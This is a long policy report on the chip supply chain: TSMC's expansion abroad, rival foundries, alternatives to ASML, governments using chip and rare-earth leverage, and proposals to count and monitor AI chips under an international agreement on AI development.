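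The plan to make A14 chips in Arizona doesn't necessarily break the government's promise to keep the newest technology in Taiwan. TSMC will start A14 production in Taiwan in 2028 and could add it in Arizona years later. TSMC's main research teams are in Taiwan, and Wei says a new node now takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production. An American fab could therefore receive a process soon after it was ready and still depend on Taiwan for the next one.

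People in Taiwan disagree about whether the move is good for the island. The government presents Arizona as an extension of an industry that is also growing at home. Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the trade talks, said in February 2026 that Lutnick's goal of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States was impossible. She argued that an ecosystem built over decades could not simply be relocated.

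The opposition Kuomintang argues that the government is giving away Taiwan's most valuable industry under American pressure. It fears the island will lose engineers, suppliers and tax revenue, and eventually some of the foreign support its chips bring. TSMC's building plans support the government's view for now, since about two-thirds of the new factories will be in Taiwan. But the opposition has a point about the trend, because in six years TSMC's Arizona plan has grown from one fab to as many as ten. Each expansion followed negotiations in which Washington could bargain with tariffs or subsidies.

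### TSMC in Japan and Germany

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, has made chips for cameras and cars since late 2024, according to TrendForce. TSMC planned the second fab there for older processes but switched it to 3 nm, and expects volume production in 2028. The second fab will be the first TSMC fab outside Taiwan and the United States that can make current AI dies. Those dies will still have to be packaged elsewhere.

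The fab under construction in Dresden, Germany, will use much older nodes to make chips for cars and industrial equipment. It should help European carmakers in a shortage, but it won't supply dies for AI accelerators.

In October 2026 Wei also said TSMC was assessing sites in Texas. The company was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, the chip factory project led by Elon Musk, but insisted on running any shared fab itself. The talks could give TSMC more American capacity but would not give its customers a second supplier.

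### Intel, Samsung and Rapidus

A second supplier would have to be another company with a leading-edge process. Intel began making processors on 18A, its 2 nm-class process, in Arizona in 2025. In October of that year, its finance chief said yields were good enough to supply the processors but not yet to earn the profit margins Intel wanted.

Intel also has political support. The US government took a stake of about 10% in August 2025. A month later, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion and design products jointly with Intel, but it did not commit to having Intel make its accelerators. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would use Intel's 18A process for one of its own chips. Intel told investors in January 2026 that it expected customers to decide on 14A, its next process, between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027.

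Samsung has a clearer AI order. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from it by the end of 2033. The order is mainly for Tesla's AI6 processor for cars and robots, which Samsung will make at a new fab in Taylor, Texas. Groq, an American AI chip designer, chose Samsung's 4 nm process in 2023, and Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025. Samsung also makes HBM and does its own packaging, so it could in principle make a whole AI processor without TSMC.

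The main doubt about Samsung is its yields. Korean press reports in late 2025 put the yield of its 2 nm phone processor at around 50–60%. If the chip measures 1.2 cm², a 55% yield implies about 0.5 defects per cm². At that rate, only about 2% of 8 cm² AI dies would work, or 9% if the defects are strongly clustered. Spare circuits would make some of the faulty dies usable, and Samsung has had a year to improve since then. But a process that is good enough for phones can still be far too expensive for the largest accelerators.

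Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy state support, licensed its 2 nm technology from IBM. It made its first working test transistors at a pilot line in Hokkaido in July 2025. These show that the basic process works, but Rapidus still has to learn how to make large chips at a steady yield, and it has no older products to practise on. It aims to begin mass production in 2027, five years after its founding, which is about as long as TSMC says an experienced foundry needs for one new node.

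Even if a rival foundry had a good process, chip designers couldn't switch to it quickly in an emergency. Engineers fit a chip's design to one foundry's transistors and wiring, so moving an accelerator from TSMC to Intel or Samsung means redoing much of the layout, making new masks and testing the result, which usually takes more than a year. Designers who want a backup have to pay for a second version while TSMC is still delivering the first.

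### Alternatives to ASML

Spreading production beyond Taiwan does not reduce the world's dependence on ASML, because every fab in Arizona, Texas or Japan that makes leading-edge chips also needs its EUV machines. Buyers have some choice in older lithography, since Nikon still makes immersion machines and plans a new one for about 2028 that should fit more easily into fabs set up around ASML's. Outside China, the best-known attempts to avoid or change EUV come from Canon, with its nanoimprint machine, and two American start-ups, xLight and Substrate.

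Canon's machine presses a patterned mask into liquid resist like a stamp, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the mask off. It needs no EUV light or complicated mirrors. Canon began selling the machine in October 2023 and said it could print 14 nm lines, close to what a standard EUV machine can do. Canon delivered one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium, in September 2024.

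Canon's stamping method can print fine lines, but it has drawbacks in mask-making, defects and speed. An EUV machine shrinks the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size, while a stamp prints at full size, so the lines on Canon's mask must be as fine as those on the chip. The mask also touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can damage the mask, and the damage then appears in every later imprint. Each imprint takes time because the liquid must fill the pattern. If each imprint takes 1.5 seconds and a wafer needs 100, one station finishes 24 wafers an hour, compared with 220 for ASML's main EUV model. Canon can put several stations in one machine, which increases speed but does not reduce defects.

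Memory makers have shown the most interest in nanoimprint, because memory chips have repeating patterns and spare cells that can replace faulty ones. AI logic dies are large and tolerate fewer defects. Canon has demonstrated a working machine and fine patterns, but not the low defect rates over long production runs that a foundry would need.

xLight wants to replace only the light source. It plans to send electrons from a particle accelerator through rows of magnets, which make them give off EUV light, and to share that light among several lithography machines. Pat Gelsinger, the former Intel chief executive, is its executive chairman, and in December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in it. The company aimed to have a prototype in 2028. Accelerators elsewhere already produce such light, so the physics is well established, but xLight has yet to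 show that it can supply a fab reliably and at a reasonable cost. If it succeeds, chipmakers will still need ASML's stages and Zeiss's mirrors.

Substrate has the more ambitious plan. It wants to use X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, and to run its own fabs instead of selling machines. When it introduced itself in October 2025, it had raised $100 million and published images of lines about 12 nm wide. The images are evidence that it can print fine features, but not that it can align dozens of layers, expose wafers quickly or make a working processor. Substrate aims to produce chips by 2028, which leaves very little time to develop those abilities. IBM and others spent years on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s and gave up, partly because the masks were hard to make.

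TSMC doesn't seem to expect a replacement for ASML's machines soon. Wei said in October 2026 that the company would begin using ASML's High-NA machines in 2030 and move towards larger masks in 2031. Larger masks could remove the need to print a large die in two halves, which is one of High-NA's drawbacks for AI chips.

ASML is expanding mainly at home. It plans a second campus in Eindhoven, near its Veldhoven headquarters, with room for up to 20,000 employees. In 2024 the Dutch government and the region promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and the power grid, after ASML suggested it might expand abroad. ASML has also opened a repair and training centre in Hwaseong, South Korea, and a training centre in Phoenix to support nearby fabs, but it still assembles its EUV machines in Veldhoven.

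## How much power do the two positions give, and who can use it?

The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle stop exports of machines and chips that the whole AI industry needs. They have mostly used this power when the US government wanted them to, and they would find it very hard to use against the United States.

### Control over the hubs of a network

The best-known account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that global networks tend to form around a few hubs because a newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everyone already uses. Companies build the hubs to save money, but a government with authority over one can also use it to collect information about whatever passes through. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which a few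 guards could observe everyone. The government can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. American officials searched its records for terrorist funding after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and again in 2018.

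To use a hub this way, a government needs jurisdiction over it and suitable laws and agencies. The United States, for example, could make internet companies hand over data but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off the internet. If a hub is spread across several countries, their governments may have to act together. Farrell and Newman expected only the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China to benefit much from this kind of power, though other countries might be able to cause disruption.

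TSMC and ASML fit the description of a hub fairly well, because each has a lead that reinforces itself and is hard to bypass. But they give a much poorer view of the network than SWIFT does. Neither company can see where a finished AI server ends up, and American rules require TSMC to report much of what it learns about new chip designers to the US government.

The power to cut others off is lopsided too. If a product needs essential parts from several countries, any one of them can stop production, but none can guarantee it. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments can therefore make export controls stricter than Washington wants, but they can't for long allow a sale that Washington is determined to prevent, because ASML needs light sources from San Diego and TSMC's fabs need American machines. Being able to tighten controls is of little use to them, because their companies make money by selling,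 and their disputes with Washington are nearly always about wanting to sell more.

| Government | What it could stop | What would make this costly |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Delivery and servicing of ASML's machines | ASML's American parts, lost sales, reliance on NATO |
| Taiwan | Chips leaving TSMC's Taiwanese fabs | American machines, software and customers, need for American arms |
| United States | TSMC's sales to chosen customers, ASML's EUV machines | American companies need the chips, and allies may stop cooperating |
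| China | Rare earths, gallium, chips assembled in China | Lost exports, and new refineries and factories elsewhere |

Dutch export licensing rules also cover machines bound for the United States, so the government could in principle take the drastic step of refusing them to Intel, Micron and TSMC's American fabs. Washington could then hold back the light sources, and ASML would have no EUV machines to deliver to anyone. Both sides would lose a great deal, but the United States could also threaten tariffs or reduce its military support for Europe, while the Netherlands has little else to threaten with.

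Taiwan's position is even weaker. Customers in North America provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and the United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier. A Taiwanese chip embargo against the United States would hurt the one country that might help defend the island. Taiwan's leverage is more useful in negotiations, where officials can remind Americans that they depend on Taiwanese chips without threatening to withhold them.

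### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, a company in Nijmegen, makes transistors and other basic chips, many of them for cars. It doesn't make AI chips, but a dispute over the company pitted the government with authority over its headquarters against the one with authority over its main assembly plant.

Nexperia belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced", according to court papers described in DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). The chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. At the end of September, BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one.

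The Dutch economics ministry intervened one day after it became clear that the rule would cover Nexperia, as van Gerven (2025) reported in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*. It used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European enterprise, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Separately, several Nexperia directors went to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the company's shares under an administrator.

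The minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that no other country had pressured him. He did have his own reasons to act. The judges found that Zhang had ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, although Nexperia needed only about a third of that amount. The ministry had also supported plans since 2023 to make Nexperia less dependent on China. But the June warning and the timing strongly suggest that the American rule mattered too, probably by turning a long-running worry into an emergency.

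In early October, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The company makes its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers in several countries warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America.

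Chip shipments began to resume after Presidents Trump and Xi reached a trade deal at the end of October, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) credits the US–China deal with the promise to resume supplies, and mentions that the Netherlands had been seeking an exemption for Nexperia from the Affiliates Rule. The US suspended that rule for a year as part of the same deal. The US and China therefore settled both measures in talks that did not include the Netherlands.

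The company itself hasn't recovered. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension*, 2026). The court said the minister's order had played no part in its decision (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). By September the Chinese arm was getting wafers from Chinese manufacturers, and its head told Yicai Global that its three main product lines would have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year.

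On November 11, 2026, the court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says the fines could reach €300 million and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Nexperia is also claiming $2 billion in damages (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thinks the two halves of the company could reunite (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026). But each half is now building what it used to get from the other.

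Dutch judges could take control of Nexperia's shares but could not make a factory in Dongguan ship its chips. ASML is much less exposed to China, because it doesn't depend on a Chinese plant to finish its machines. The United States is the country that could do to ASML what China did to Nexperia.

### Taiwan's chip limits on South Africa

In September 2025, Taiwan tried to use chip exports as leverage in its own dispute with South Africa. South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted it to leave Pretoria, the capital. Taiwan blamed Chinese pressure for this. On September 23, Taiwan's trade authority announced that companies would need approval to export 47 products to South Africa, including many kinds of chips. The rule was due to take effect about two months later.

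Two days after the announcement, Taiwan's foreign ministry suspended the plan, saying that South Africa had asked for talks. A South African official had meanwhile pointed out that his country supplies platinum-group metals, which the chip industry needs.

If the aim was to get South Africa to negotiate, the threat worked quickly. But South Africa was about the easiest target Taiwan could have chosen, because it buys few advanced chips and a halt would have cost TSMC almost nothing. The measure might not have worked for long either. Taiwan has the hub, but it lacks some of the legal reach that Farrell and Newman think a government needs, and it has nothing comparable to the American Foreign Direct Product Rule. It could have stopped direct shipments, but South African companies could have bought many of the same chips from distributors in other countries, or inside finished electronics from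 China.

A similar threat against a large economy would be riskier. Taiwan's chip industry depends on customers believing that politics won't interrupt their orders. Each time the government restricts chips over a diplomatic dispute, it gives customers another reason to want fabs outside Taiwan.

### China's rare-earth rules

China controls other inputs that chipmakers and toolmakers need. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, polishing powders and some coatings. The motors that move the wafer in lithography machines contain rare-earth magnets. Akimitsu scores rare-earth processing at 8,100 on the concentration index, on which EUV machines score the maximum of 10,000. Gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, scores close to 9,800.

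In October 2025 China announced export rules modelled closely on American ones. They covered listed materials made abroad, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The usual American threshold is 25%. Under the Chinese rule, a German company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a €1,000 magnet containing €1 of the listed metals. China also said it would decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nm and below, certain advanced memory, and the equipment used to produce them.

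ASML said that it had enough stock for the short term. Taiwan's economy ministry expected little effect on chipmaking, because Taiwanese fabs used different rare earths and Taiwan got most of its supply from elsewhere. ASML also builds only a few hundred machines a year, so it could store several years' worth of magnets at little cost. The rules could still have hurt the companies' suppliers, which may not know where the metals in their parts come from.

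China suspended the rules for a year after the deal between Trump and Xi, so nobody found out how strictly it would apply them. On November 9, 2026, the day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). China and the United States were still negotiating a broader trade deal (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). The United States had already extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date (DIGITIMES, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule*, 2026).

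China still requires the export licences it introduced in April 2025 for seven other rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in strong magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It had also banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but has suspended that ban until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2026).

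Farrell and Newman returned to their theory in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The Weaponized World Economy*, writing that the United States was discovering how it feels to have others use its own methods against it. China got Washington to suspend a major export rule, which neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan has managed to do. China had a near-monopoly on refining rare earths, laws that let it act quickly and a market large enough to absorb some of the cost. But its position may not last as long as ASML's. Akimitsu finds that rare earths are far less concentrated in the ground than at the refinery. Other countries can therefore reduce China's share by building refineries, which would be slow and expensive but much easier than building a second ASML.

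### Pax Silica and European countermeasures

The United States is also trying to organise its allies. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to sign. The Netherlands attended the launch but didn't sign until June 2026. That same month, its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act.

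Taiwan took part in the launch as a guest, not a signatory, although it makes most of the chips the declaration is about. In January 2026 it signed a separate statement with the United States supporting the pact's principles. Most signatories have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and some would be reluctant to anger Beijing by admitting it as an equal. Taiwan therefore deals with the group mainly through Washington, which makes it even harder for Taiwan to use its position independently.

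For the Netherlands, membership has not settled the argument over ASML. In November Sjoerdsma told parliament that his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He also complained that the United States lets China buy certain advanced AI chips while asking allies for tighter controls. If the US bill to curb ASML sales became law, the Dutch government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited in the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech*). The day before Sjoerdsma spoke, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers had reaffirmed their dialogue on export controls.

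The EU has two main legal tools. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign laws. The EU updated it in 2018, when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing access to the American market. ASML would face a harder version of the same choice. It could obey Washington and pay European penalties, or disobey and risk losing the light sources for all its EUV machines.

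The other tool, the anti-coercion instrument, took effect in December 2023 and puts pressure on the foreign government instead. It lets the EU respond to economic coercion with tariffs or with limits on services, investment and public contracts. At least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must first agree that coercion has taken place. The instrument is a more serious threat because American technology and financial companies earn a great deal in Europe. But governments that rely on American military support may not want a trade war over ASML's sales to China, and the process would take months. The instrument would be most useful for strengthening Dutch requests for exemptions.

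### Counting AI chips for an international agreement

Some AI safety researchers want to use the same narrow supply chain to enforce limits on AI. The most ambitious plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation which warns that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement led by the United States and China. A council of the two countries would run it and could admit others with particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate.

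The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in training, so 16 of them would take roughly five years to reach the upper limit.

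To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. These centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. Inspectors would first count the chips, for example by monitoring fabs, and then keep them under observation with cameras or with location checks built into the chips.

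A count of AI dies is more reliable if inspectors compare records from several companies. Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 wafers of a large AI die in a month. At a yield of 45%, each wafer gives about 29 working dies, or 290,000 from all the wafers. If the foundry falsely reports a yield of 40%, it declares only about 260,000 and can hide the other 30,000, enough for 15,000 accelerators with two dies each. An inspector who counted only wafers could easily miss this, because yields vary.

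But those 15,000 accelerators also need 120,000 stacks of HBM, most likely from South Korea, and about 940 wafers of CoWoS packaging. If memory makers have sold 120,000 more stacks than the declared accelerators can use, inspectors know that something is wrong. To hide the chips, the foundry would need help from a memory maker and a packaging plant, probably in different countries.

Inspectors could also track EUV machines. A single machine that exposes 220 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time can do the EUV work for about 9,000 wafers a month on a 5 nm-class process. That is enough for roughly 130,000 two-die accelerators, so inspectors would have to account for every machine. This is feasible because only a few hundred exist, all made by ASML, and they need regular servicing. Inspectors could use the machines' logs to see how many wafers each had exposed.

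The American foundry rule is already a limited, one-sided version of this system, but it doesn't track the chips after approved companies buy them.

### How the count could fail

Monitoring factories does not track chips that have already left them. A hidden stock of 1,000 H100s, or about 0.006% of the world's AI computing power, could reach the agreement's upper limit in about a month. Scher and colleagues propose looking for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence agencies, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. These methods could probably find most large data centres, but would be unlikely to find every group of 1,000 chips.

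Starting monitoring early would help. If the stock of computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made after monitoring began would account for 70% of it within a year and 91% within two. But the old chips would still exist, and an agreement that stopped growth would also stop new chips from reducing their share. Even if 9% of the old chips failed permanently each year, which is a high estimate, half would still work after seven years.

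China's separate supply chain is less of a problem for this plan than for export controls, since China would be one of the agreement's leaders and would have to admit inspectors to SMIC and its memory makers. Huawei's small output also makes inspection easier for now. But SMIC's 7 nm process uses no EUV machines, so inspectors would have to watch many more machines, the immersion ones. If Chinese companies start building their own immersion machines, ASML's records will no longer show where all the machines are.

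Export controls therefore both help and hinder a future agreement. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that must cooperate. But the controls also give China a stronger reason to build machines that nobody outside China can count.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or limiting chips and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as meters built into the chips, are the least developed. Such meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in 2027, they would be common between 2032 and 2035, around when the AI Futures Project expects China to make 7 nm chips at scale with its own machines. Ansari warns that chipmaking may have become less concentrated by then. Inspectors could start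 sooner with seals, cameras and visits, as Scher and Thiergart also suggest doing until better technology is available.

Better algorithms are a harder problem. If researchers cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, after three years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what now takes 27 times as many. Even a perfect count of chips wouldn't prevent that. Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's members lower the limits, and would ban research that makes dangerous AI cheaper to build, enforcing the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a few researchers with laptops are much harder to monitor than a fab. The supply chain gives inspectors some time, but less each year if the research continues.

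Training across many small sites could also get around the limit on unmonitored chips. Scher and Thiergart's most practical answer is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group, so they could answer users' questions but not share the work of a large training run. This could work in data centres that inspectors can visit, but not in hidden ones.

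Finally, the countries with the factories would have to let inspectors in. Taiwan would not want Chinese inspectors near TSMC's trade secrets, and Beijing would object to any treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear plants are a partial precedent. Taiwan isn't a member of the agency, but inspections have continued for decades under a 1971 agreement that also includes the United States. A neutral agency could count chips in a similar way, with inspectors seeing wafer totals and sealed packages but not how the chips are made.

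Scher and Thiergart accept that verification needs strong political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition of the United States and China could persuade nearly every other country to take part, with sanctions if necessary. They are probably right about the Netherlands and Taiwan, which could hardly resist pressure from both. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments would have more influence if only the United States wanted the inspections, because it would need their help to monitor the factories and would have to seek it without China adding pressure.
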